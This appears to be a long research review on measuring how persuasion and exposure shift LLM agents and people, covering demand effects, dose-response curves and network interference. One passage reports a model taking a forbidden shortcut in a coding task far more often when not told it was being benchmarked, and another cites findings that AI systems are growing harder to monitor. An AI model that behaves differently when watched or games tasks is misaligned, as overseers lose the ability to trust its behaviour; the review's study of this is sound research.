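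The targets' answers became more extreme than in the control conversations on all six measures, and more so when the influencer reinforced a belief the character already cared about. But the influencer's instructions set its own answers on several of the same scales. It was told to always feel 100 toward supporters and 0 toward opponents, and to spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief. The neutral influencer was told to feel 50 toward both groups and spend no time or money. If the influencers mentioned these figures, the targets may have moved toward them, which would be closer to copying a number than to adopting a more extreme belief.

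The researchers considered whether the targets were drifting toward higher numbers or trying to please. Before the conversation, each target had named a second belief that fitted with its important one. After the influencer reinforced the important belief, answers about the second belief also became more extreme, while answers about an unimportant belief stayed fairly stable and low. This is good evidence against a general drift.

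It's weaker evidence that the model has a connected system of beliefs. In one pair, the important belief was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and the second was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. These are nearly the same claim, so a target that was only agreeing with the influencer would probably support both. A harder test would use a belief that follows from the first but shares none of its wording, or a task in which the character has to give something up for it.

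In about 2.5% of conversations in which the influencer reinforced a belief, the target rated supporters lower than opponents. Asking the target to explain its answers showed that it had sometimes confused the two groups. One target that considered heavy social media use harmful rated "supporters" 30 and "opponents" 80 because it took supporters to mean people who favor heavy use. Such errors explained why criticizing opponents seemed to produce less affective polarization than other tactics.

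The 3,309 personas were all given to one small Llama model, so they show that the result holds across many character descriptions, not across many agents. A second small model, Qwen3 8B, gave similar results, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Llama. These results are weak evidence about larger models, or about an agent that handles a user's money without playing a character. The model spends no money when its character says it would pay $500 a month, so a test with a real budget and a payment tool would be more informative.

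The results are also poor evidence about people, as Seckin and colleagues acknowledge. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models the same information that participants had received in a survey experiment on perceived accuracy. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but effect sizes varied between models and did not consistently match the human results.

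With simulated people, the treatment can also change whom the model is simulating. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) states the consequence bluntly in its subtitle: "Your LLM-Simulated Experiment is an Observational Study". Suppose a prompt describes a voter without mentioning a party, and the treatment is a statement in favor of gun rights. The model may play a Republican where it would otherwise have played an independent. The two groups would then differ in who answered as well as in what they read, despite random assignment. Detailed personas reduce this risk, and asking simulated users about their party and other traits can help detect it.

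### Models that know the experiment

A model may have read about a classic psychology experiment and its results during training. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much this matters by running such experiments with and without naming them in the prompt. Bose also compared the textbook version of each task with an invented version with the same structure.

One was Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. About a third of human answers follow the group. Three open models almost never followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the two Llama models still answered correctly, but gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83% of cases (95% interval 76 to 89), often after giving the correct length. With the invented version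 of the task, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 39% of cases.

This looks like a demand effect, though it may not have involved an attempt to please anyone. The name "Asch conformity experiment" includes the word "conformity", which could work as an instruction. Bose suggests giving a task the wrong name to see which behavior follows. The model answered correctly when it received the textbook task without its name, so there is no sign that recognizing the task was enough to produce conformity.

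Four other experiments, run only on gpt-oss-120B, gave different patterns. Naming the experiment also produced a framing effect, in which the model tended to choose a sure option when the prompt described outcomes as gains but not when it described them as losses. The name made little difference to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. The number had no effect when the model could recall the true quantity, but the model nearly copied it when the quantity was invented, a sensible response if the number is the only information available. The model never showed the sunk cost effect, a tendency to continue a failing project because of past spending. Bose therefore argues against giving a model a single bias score.

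In the last experiment, the model had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, and it often refused. When the prompt named the textbook groups and the experiment, the model refused in 23.8% of cases without a persona, but in about 2% with either an agreeable or a disagreeable one. Leaving out refusals can make favoritism appear to differ between conditions. Suppose that in each of two conditions, the model would favor its own group in 50 of 100 runs and be even-handed in the rest. If it instead refuses in 24 of the even-handed runs in the first condition and two in the second, it favors its own group in 66% of the remaining runs in the first and 51% in the second. An experimenter should therefore count refusals as a separate outcome. Bose's software at first recorded refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognize curly apostrophes.

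Newer models can also respond to a more general hint that someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The test covered one environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

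Mummolo and Peterson's design would also work for agents. An experimenter can add a line about the study's purpose to a random half of the runs with the persuasive text and a random half of those with neutral text. If the persuasive text raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points with or without the line, knowing the purpose probably doesn't explain the effect. If it raises support by 10 points with the line and 2 without it, much of the 10-point effect depends on the line. But an agent may suspect a test even without the line. Its written reasoning may reveal this, although the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

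## How the response grows with the dose

Most feed experiments compare two conditions, such as a feed with reshared posts and one without them, so they measure the response to only one dose. If an experiment shows no effect, the content may have no influence, or the dose may have been too small. If it shows a clear effect, half the dose might have had half the effect, the full effect or none.

Researchers have good reasons to stop at two conditions. Each additional dose needs its own group, and splitting the same participants among more groups makes every comparison less precise. Even a third dose may not help much when the estimates are noisy. In the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues on X, a 91% cut in hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party, and a 23% increase made them 2.48 degrees colder. The point estimates imply that each percentage point of added hostility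 had almost five times the effect of each point removed, but a straight line, with effects of about 2.4 degrees for the cut and 0.6 for the increase, also fits within both confidence intervals.

In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a second dose adds. Participants read an MSNBC article for legalizing marijuana, a Fox News article against it or an article about grocery shopping, and then read another article a week later. People who read the same outlet's article in both weeks did not reliably differ from those who read it only in the second. The estimate was too imprecise to be informative, since two Fox articles could have had anywhere from −5 to almost 6 times the effect of one. The researchers calculated that even an experiment with only three groups would need about 12,000 people if the second article had as much effect as the first,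 and more if it had less.

### Units of dose

Researchers also have to decide what a larger dose is. In an invented example, two feeds contain posts in favor of a proposed tax:

| Unit | Feed A | Feed B | Larger dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable posts a day | 4 | 10 | B |
| Share of the feed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | A |
| Favorable text a day | 800 tokens | 500 tokens | A |
| Repetitions of the same argument | 1 | 10 | B |
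| Average rank of the favorable posts | 3rd | 60th | A |
| Length of exposure | 14 days | 3 days | A |

Suppose feed B contains more posts arguing for a view than feed A does, but those posts make up a smaller share of the feed. If feed B changes more minds, a researcher who measures the dose in posts will conclude that the response rises with the dose, while one who measures it as a share of the feed will conclude that the response falls.

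The best unit for measuring the dose depends on how the content influences the reader. Someone who follows the majority should respond to the share of favorable posts, and someone who weighs arguments should respond to the number of different arguments. Someone who reads only the first five posts won't respond to anything below them. In a feed of fixed length, the number of favorable posts and their share rise together, so an experimenter can't tell which one matters. Adding 20 neutral posts to feed A would separate the two, because it would halve the share without changing the number.

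### Random doses in experiments on people

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) came close to measuring a dose-response curve. The experiment covered 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. One treated group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time someone in these groups loaded their feed, Facebook omitted each post of the targeted kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID.

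Each treated group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Separate controls were necessary because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so the same omission probability produced different doses. Omitting 10% of positive posts removed 4.7% of the feed, while omitting 10% of negative posts removed 2.2%.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by only 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 SD. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points.

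The researchers used the omission probabilities only as weights, so that people who lost more posts counted for more in the average. If the probabilities were evenly spread, the weighted result describes people who lost about 61% of the posts in question. The 0.1-point drop fits a straight line, but it also fits a threshold, with no effect below 50% omission and a drop of 0.14 points above it. Comparing people with different probabilities could have helped distinguish these shapes. The effect was more than five standard errors from zero, so the data might have supported at least a rough curve.

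The experiment is better known for the dispute over consent. Verma (2014), the editor of the journal *PNAS*, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out when it collected the data.

In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) also randomized the dose, varying the volume and launch date of television ads for the incumbent Texas governor, Rick Perry, across media markets in 2006. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, that the maximum volume improved Perry's relative standing by 6 percentage points. On average, the ads raised it by 4.73 points in the weeks they aired, but the effect in the following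 week was −0.17 points, practically zero.

If an effect disappears this quickly, the total number of ads over a campaign is a poor measure of dose. If two voters have each seen 50 ads, the one who saw them this week will probably respond more than the one who saw them last month.

The same dose can also affect groups differently. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) describes a week-long experiment with an online news portal, in which researchers randomly varied the balance between outlets from a person's own side and the other side. A feed featuring the other side's outlets weakened Democrats' belief that Fox News is unfair but did not do the same for Republicans' view of MSNBC, a difference that an average over both parties would hide.

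### A month of CNN

A month of cable news is a much stronger treatment than most changes to a feed. *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) studied regular Fox News viewers shortly before the 2020 election. According to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), the researchers recruited 763 people and offered about 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and took weekly quizzes to show that they had watched.

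This adds up to about 23 hours of television. Meta's experiment on like-minded sources removed roughly three to seven like-minded political posts a day. At ten seconds per post, that is less than two hours of reading over three months.

The viewers learned from CNN. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding. But their attitudes toward policing, race and climate change stayed largely the same, and they did not trust Biden more. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox and their earlier opinions.

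Even this treatment gives only one point on the curve, and the dose is less certain than the 5.8 hours suggest. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying they did not explicitly tell the treated group to stop watching Fox, so some people may have watched CNN in addition to Fox.

### Doses that people choose

CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that people in the initial recruitment pool watched between 500 and 14,400 minutes of Fox a month, or about 8 to 240 hours. An analyst could plot their opinions against those hours, which might seem to fill in the rest of the curve.

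A plot of viewers' conservatism against the hours of Fox they choose to watch would not show the effect of watching, because their opinions determine how much they watch. Suppose Fox has no influence. Mildly conservative viewers score 60 on a scale of conservatism and choose to watch 10 hours a month, while strongly conservative viewers score 80 and choose 110 hours. The plot then rises by 20 points over 100 hours, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that each hour adds 0.2 points.

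The same problem exists within the group offered payment. Its members chose how many hours of CNN to watch, and someone who watched ten hours a week may have been more open to CNN's coverage from the start than someone who watched two. The random offer allows a fair comparison between the whole group and the control group, but not between these two viewers. In Bail's Twitter experiment, the estimates grew with compliance, but this apparent response to dose is open to a similar objection.

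To measure the curve, researchers could randomly offer people payment for two, five or ten hours a week and compare the groups as assigned.

An agent that searches the web also chooses its dose by deciding when to stop reading, so the number of pages it opens is no better a guide to how the response grows with the dose.

### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Experimenters can set an agent's dose directly, as Geng and colleagues did in two of their experiments. Their main results come from one fixed amount of each activity. They recorded the position a model stated and the action it chose, both before and after the activity. Each available action implied a position. For example, a model might say it supports veganism and then choose between a vegan restaurant and another one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed, with statements listed first and actions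 second. In the persuasion column, another model argued from facts and data for ten rounds.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

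Each column shows a different kind of exposure rather than a different dose of the same kind, and the first two columns cover different topics from the last two. The larger shifts on the left therefore do not show that ten rounds of argument are a larger dose than a book. A model may also change its answer just because it is asked twice, so a proper dose-response curve needs a baseline measurement with nothing between the two questions.

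Geng and colleagues tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet over conversations of two to ten rounds. The models' stated positions shifted early and then leveled off, but their actions kept changing as the conversation continued. An experimenter who stopped after two rounds would see most of the effect on statements but much less of the effect on actions, and might wrongly conclude that the model's behavior was stable.

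They also gave four models reading material of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. With two conservative texts, including *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, longer reading generally produced larger shifts, and the shifts were still growing at 80,000 tokens. With two progressive texts, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. This difference may be due mostly to the models' starting positions rather than the texts, because the models started out mostly progressive and had more room to move in a conservative direction.

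The length of a text is also a crude measure of how much relevant material it contains. In a smaller test on three conservative texts and ten political topics, the researchers hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. Grok 4 still changed its position in 90.0% of cases, compared with 76.7% when it read only the ten most closely related sentences. With about 30 cases in each condition, the difference is only four cases. Ten closely related sentences can apparently have most of the effect of a long text, but the text can also have a large effect without them.

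Other experiments have varied the number of items or the length of a message. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) tested how the number of reviews in the context affected Qwen 2.5 7B's rating. One negative review tended to move the rating more than one positive review. Adding more positive reviews had a weak further effect, and adding more negative ones had almost none, so the difference disappeared as the number grew. A test with only one review would have suggested a general bias toward negative reviews.

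*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of the messages that one model wrote to persuade another. Longer messages usually changed more answers, especially on objective questions, although the paper cautions against overly long ones. A higher limit allows more arguments as well as more words, so these results do not isolate the effect of length.

### A formula for the curve

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for how a model's behavior changes with the number of examples in its context. Each example was a question like "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by the answer that one character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, would give. After $N$ examples, the researchers asked the model a new question and measured the probability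 that its answer matched the character's. The character's answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so a model could not do well by always answering "yes".

The derivation starts from the odds of the behavior, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the examples equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable the examples are if the character is the right pattern to follow than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into an addition:

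$$\text{log odds after} = \text{log odds before} + \text{evidence from the examples}$$

If every example added the same amount of evidence, the last term would grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier work found that models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the $n$th example adds $A\,n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The total is then approximately

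$$\int_0^N A\,n^{-\alpha}\,dn=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Writing $\gamma$ for $A/(1-\alpha)$ and $p_0$ for the probability before any examples gives

$$\ln\frac{p_N}{1-p_N}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

As the dose increases, the log-odds of the response keep rising, but more and more slowly. The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, changing slowly near 0% and 100% and fastest around 50%.

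Suppose an agent starts with a 5% probability of recommending a product, the coefficient $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the exponent $1-\alpha$ is 0.7. The starting log odds are −2.94. Ten examples add $0.6\times10^{0.7}=3.01$, which raises the log odds to 0.06 and the probability to about 52%. The last column shows a second agent with the same $\gamma$ and exponent but a starting probability of 0.5%.

| Examples | First agent | Second agent |
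|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 52% | 9% |
| 30 | 97% | 77% |

In a test with one example, the first agent's probability of recommending the product would rise by less than 4 percentage points, and the test would miss the steep part of the curve between 3 and 10 examples. The second agent's probability would rise by only 0.4 points, so it would look almost immune, but 30 examples would make it recommend the product most of the time.

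The formula also gives the number of examples at which the behavior becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-\ln\left(p_0/(1-p_0)\right)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This is about 10 for the first agent and 22 for the second.

The first example multiplies the odds by 1.8 for both agents, so they respond equally to evidence. In percentage points, however, the first agent looks nine times as susceptible as the second after one example, while the second moves more between 10 and 30 examples. Percentage points show the practical effect at a given dose, but they depend on the agent's starting position as well as its responsiveness. This may be one reason *Persuasion Propagation* found that susceptibility, measured at a single dose, did not predict changes in behavior.

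### How far to trust the formula

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples. Across five characters, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on data they had not used to fit the formula. Two other small models and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results, though the 70B model needed only a few examples to start imitating a character. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for characters the model already resembled.

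These fits are impressive, but the 0.98 is weaker evidence about new doses than it appears. The researchers also pushed the model toward or away from each character by changing its internal activations, a method called activation steering. In the formula, this adds a constant to the log odds. The held-out data came from other steering strengths, not from larger numbers of examples. The fit therefore shows that the formula works for new combinations of steering strength and number of examples within the range they studied, but not that a curve fitted to 10 examples would predict the response to 100.

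Steering shows that a relation between dose and response can hold in one range and fail outside it. At moderate strengths, stronger steering toward a character made the model more likely to give that character's answers, as predicted. At very high strengths this no longer held, and the model's answers fell back to chance, even with many examples in the context.

The examples also differ from what an agent usually reads. They all fit the same behavior, while web pages often disagree with each other. In the theory, an example that fits the opposite behavior should count as evidence against the character, but these experiments did not test sets containing both kinds of example. Each example also demonstrated how to answer, which may influence a model differently from an article that argues for a position.

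The researchers also fitted the formula to averages, which can be smooth even when the individual responses are not. Suppose an agent's recommendation on each of 100 topics switches abruptly, on some topics after two pages and on others after 20. The average over all the topics will still rise gradually. Someone who needs to know what the agent will do on one topic has to measure that topic separately.

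### Junk posts in training data

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, varied the dose in training data instead of in context. They trained Llama 3 8B further on Twitter posts, then briefly trained it to follow instructions. The amount of text was about the same each time, but the share of "junk" posts was 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality and labeled them as junk if they had superficial topics or attention-seeking language. Scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better for reasoning, which the researchers tested with school science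 questions, and worse for the other two measures.

| Outcome and kind of junk | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, short and popular | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Reasoning, low quality | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Following harmful requests, short and popular | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy, short and popular | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
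| Psychopathy, low quality | 25.8 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 9.3 | 46.1 |

The same model shows several different curves. With short and popular posts, reasoning declines slowly at first and then faster as their share rises. With low-quality posts, reasoning stays level up to 80% junk and drops only when all the posts are junk, which looks like a threshold. The tendency to follow harmful requests jumps between 20% and 50% junk, after which more junk adds almost nothing. The psychopathy score, in the last row, falls until the share reaches 80% and then rises sharply.

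Some of these details may be noise, because the scores for the mixtures have no confidence intervals. The zigzags in the psychopathy scores need to be repeated over several training runs before anyone tries to explain them. The steady decline in the first row is more convincing, because all five points fit it.

Reducing the share of junk also increased the amount of good text, because the total amount of text was fixed and comparison posts replaced the junk. The threshold in the second row could mean that the model tolerates up to 80% junk, or that 20% good text is enough to protect it. The researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the amount of junk constant and varying the amount of good text.

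At a dose of 0% short, popular posts, the model still trained on long, unpopular ones. Before any training on posts, it scored 77.2 on reasoning and 2.2 on psychopathy. The 0% dose raised its psychopathy score to 39.7, about half the increase that the 100% dose produced. Comparing only 0% with 100% would have missed that half.

"Short and popular" also combines two properties. When Xing and colleagues selected junk posts by popularity alone, reasoning scores were 16.6 points lower than with the control posts, compared with 10.0 points lower when they selected by length alone. Length had the larger effect on finding and using information in long texts, lowering scores by 16.9 points against 13.7 for popularity. A different mix of popular and short posts could therefore produce a different curve, even with the same shares of junk.

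### Predicting doses nobody tested

The model's reasoning score was 8.9 points lower with 100% low-quality posts than with 0%, but 0.7 points higher with 50%. An experimenter who tested only 0% and 100% and assumed a straight line between them would have predicted a loss of about 4.5 points at 50%. One who stopped at 80% would have wrongly concluded that low-quality posts do not harm reasoning.

Saturation causes a different error. If the first two favorable posts produce the whole effect, an experimenter who tests 20 posts and divides the result by 20 will report a tenth of the true effect of each of those two. Anyone who uses that figure to estimate how much two stray posts in a search result influence an agent will greatly underestimate their effect.

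A reversal is even harder to predict, because the response can rise with every dose in an experiment and still fall at the next higher dose. People may accept a few messages from a campaign but be annoyed by the fiftieth, and a model may treat a moderate number of identical reviews as evidence but a hundred as spam. A formula that always rises, like the log-odds curve, cannot describe a reversal, however well it fits the lower doses.

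An experimenter should first find out how much relevant content an agent reads in normal use. If it usually opens between 3 and 15 pages per task, measurements at only 1 and 100 pages would not show how its response changes within that range. Measurements at 3, 6, 10 and 15 pages would cover the range, although a sharp threshold could still lie between two of them.

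## Influence that passes from one subject to another

People on a social network write and reshare much of what their friends read, so one subject's response to a treatment usually affects others. If a new feed makes Anna post less about politics, her friend Ben sees less politics even though his own feed algorithm has not changed. Researchers call it interference when one subject's treatment changes another subject's outcome. Experimenters usually assume that there is no interference.

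Interference breaks the simple comparison of treated and untreated people, because the untreated group no longer shows what would have happened without the treatment. A small model makes the problem clear. Let $y$ be a person's affective polarization and

$$y = a + b\,z + c\,s$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the person's own feed demotes hostile posts and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the share of the person's friends whose feeds do the same. Suppose $b$ is −0.5 points, and $c$ is −1.5 points because people who see less hostility also write less of it. If a platform changes every feed, $z$ and $s$ both go from 0 to 1, and polarization falls by 2 points. An experiment on a few thousand scattered users changes only $z$ and measures a fall of 0.5 points. Treating half of all users still gives a difference of 0.5 points between the two groups, because about half of the friends in each group are treated.

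Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, point out that people often want to know the effect of treating everyone instead of no one, but can't observe it directly in a connected network because the network can be in only one state at a time.

Influence between users limits what all the experiments that changed individual feeds can show. When Meta gave some Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, nearly all of their friends still had ranked ones. News publishers and creators also kept writing for the ranking algorithm, since several thousand readers were too few to change a headline for. If everyone had a chronological feed, accounts that post often would reach more people, and creators might post more and worse material. On the other hand, friends might calm down. Experiments on individual feeds can't show which of these effects would be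 larger, so despite their null results, a platform-wide change could have an effect in either direction.

### Tracing a message to friends

Researchers can deal with interference by measuring it. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of about 60 million American users' feeds. It had an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 randomly chosen users saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

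People who saw the reminder with pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing (standard error 0.17). The version without pictures had no detectable effect. The researchers then compared people whose friend had received the reminder with people whose friend had not. Facebook had assigned the reminders at random, so similarities between friends can't explain a difference. Each close friend who received the reminder raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. The average user had about ten close friends, defined by how often they interacted with the user on Facebook. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting.

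Ordinary standard errors would be wrong for this comparison because it counts each person's vote once for every friend they have. Bond and colleagues kept the network and the votes as they were, reshuffled who had received which message, and recalculated the effect many times. In 95% of the reshuffles the effect fell between −0.181 and 0.174, so the actual estimate of 0.224 is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate is still imprecise. If it varies about as much as the reshuffled ones, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 0.05 to 0.40 points.

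The best-known result is that the reminder produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The second number should be treated with more caution because Facebook showed the full reminder to 98% of users, so almost everyone with ten close friends had nine or ten who received it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of roughly the last friend, and the total is right only if each of the others added as much. It is too low if the first friend to mention voting matters most, and too high if people respond only once nearly everyone around them is voting.

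Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*). The direct effect was 0.24 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44), and each close friend who received the banner added 0.10 points, again more than reshuffling would normally produce. Under a stricter definition of close friend, each person had about five, which implies about two further votes for each direct one. The replication makes it much more likely that the influence on friends is real, but it again treated nearly all users, so the vote total rests on the same assumption about adding up effects across friends.

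### Eight copies of a music market

The voting experiment followed influence through one society, while *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) compared several. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

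The eight worlds did not end up with nearly the same hits, as they should have if popularity depended only on the songs. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. This difference was larger than the one between groups of people who had chosen independently, and popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads than they did in those groups. Both effects grew in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up with almost any level of popularity.

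Suppose a researcher had run only one of these worlds, and a song had received 12% of the downloads. With thousands of participants, that figure would look very precise, but the same song might have received 2% in another world. Adding participants to the first world would not have revealed this, because they would all have been responding to the same early downloads.

### Randomizing groups of connected people

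Researchers can't make eight copies of Facebook, but they can divide its users into clusters with many friendships inside each cluster and few between them, and assign whole clusters to a treatment. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013) developed this method for social networks. In the model above, let $h$ be the share of a person's friends who belong to the same cluster, and let half of the clusters receive the treatment. Treated people then have a share $h+(1-h)/2$ of treated friends and untreated people have $(1-h)/2$. The difference in outcomes is

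$$b + h\,c$$

With 70% of friends inside the cluster, the experiment measures a fall of 1.55 points. This is much closer to the true 2 points than the 0.5 measured with individual assignment, but some bias remains because some friendships cross cluster boundaries.

Randomizing whole clusters makes the estimate less precise. People in one cluster resemble each other and live through the same events, so each additional member adds less information than an unrelated person would. If clusters have $m$ members and the correlation between two members' outcomes is $\rho$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 20,000 people in 100 clusters of 200, with a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 5, so the experiment is roughly as precise as one with 4,000 unconnected people.

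In simulations by Eckles and colleagues, cluster assignment helped most when friends influenced each other strongly and the network fell into tight groups, and helped little otherwise. Ugander (2020) notes in *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* that even with clusters, estimates often have too much variance to be useful. Clusters of friends also can't capture how national newspapers or popular creators respond, because their audiences are in every cluster.

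### Copying a whole population of agents

An experimenter can save a network of AI agents, make 20 copies, give the new feed to every agent in ten copies and leave the other ten copies alone. Eckles and colleagues call this comparison impossible for a human network.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the music experiment with copied populations of agents. The researchers generated 48 new songs and gave agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one world without recommendation counts, eight that showed the counts beside randomly ordered titles, and eight that also sorted the titles by count. A total of 168,480 agents took part, one after another.

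When agents couldn't see the counts, two random groups of 720 gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. When they could, the songs' popularity diverged between worlds. With titles in random order, outcomes were more unpredictable for all 13 models than for the human participants. With sorted titles, only Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had slightly less unpredictable outcomes than the humans. For every model, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted condition predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal in the independent world, where agents saw no counts.

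The comparison with people is loose because the agents heard no music and each had to examine exactly four songs. The comparison between worlds is much stronger. Testing agents in isolation would have shown a model with stable tastes, but would not have revealed that a population of the same agents could make almost any of several songs a hit.

### One persuader or two

Nobody in the music worlds tried to influence anyone, but *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) added agents whose goal was to persuade others. Each run had 18 to 42 agents, connected like a real group of Twitter users, who discussed a policy statement over ten rounds. The most-followed agent argued for the statement, and in half of the runs a second persuader in a distant part of the network argued against it. Testing both setups with four models, five networks, 55 statements and two repetitions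 took 4,400 runs.

After every round, each of the other agents answered a seven-option question about the statement, and the researchers converted the probabilities of the options into a score from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor). They also asked each model the same question with no persona, feed or network, and they call that answer the model's prior.

With one persuader, average scores generally moved away from the prior and toward the persuader's side. With two, they ended much closer to the prior. The opposing arguments may have canceled out, leaving the model's default view. Or the agents may have gradually dropped the opinions the researchers assigned them at the start, in which case they would have returned to the default without any persuader. The study had no runs without a persuader, so it can't separate these explanations. Agents' opinions still moved a good deal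 even when the averages ended near the prior. With two persuaders, wavering from a neutral start became the most common pattern among GPT-4o agents, at 57.8%.

The researchers recorded who wrote each post an agent saw and whether it came directly from a persuader or was passed on by another agent. The table shows how much an agent's score changed in a round for each additional exposure, as a range across the four models. Positive numbers mean the agent moved toward supporting the statement.

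| Source of the post | Direct | Relayed by another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only persuader | −0.0007 to +0.0007 | −0.0005 to +0.0001 |
| First of two, in favor | +0.0025 to +0.0055 | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| Second of two, against | −0.0069 to −0.0037 | −0.0053 to −0.0004 |

With two persuaders, direct exposure to a post was associated with movement toward the persuader who wrote it, in every model. The individual shifts were small, but over a whole run they added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relayed posts were usually associated with smaller shifts, but for the second persuader the association was significant in all four models. An agent may therefore pass on influence even if nobody has told it to persuade.

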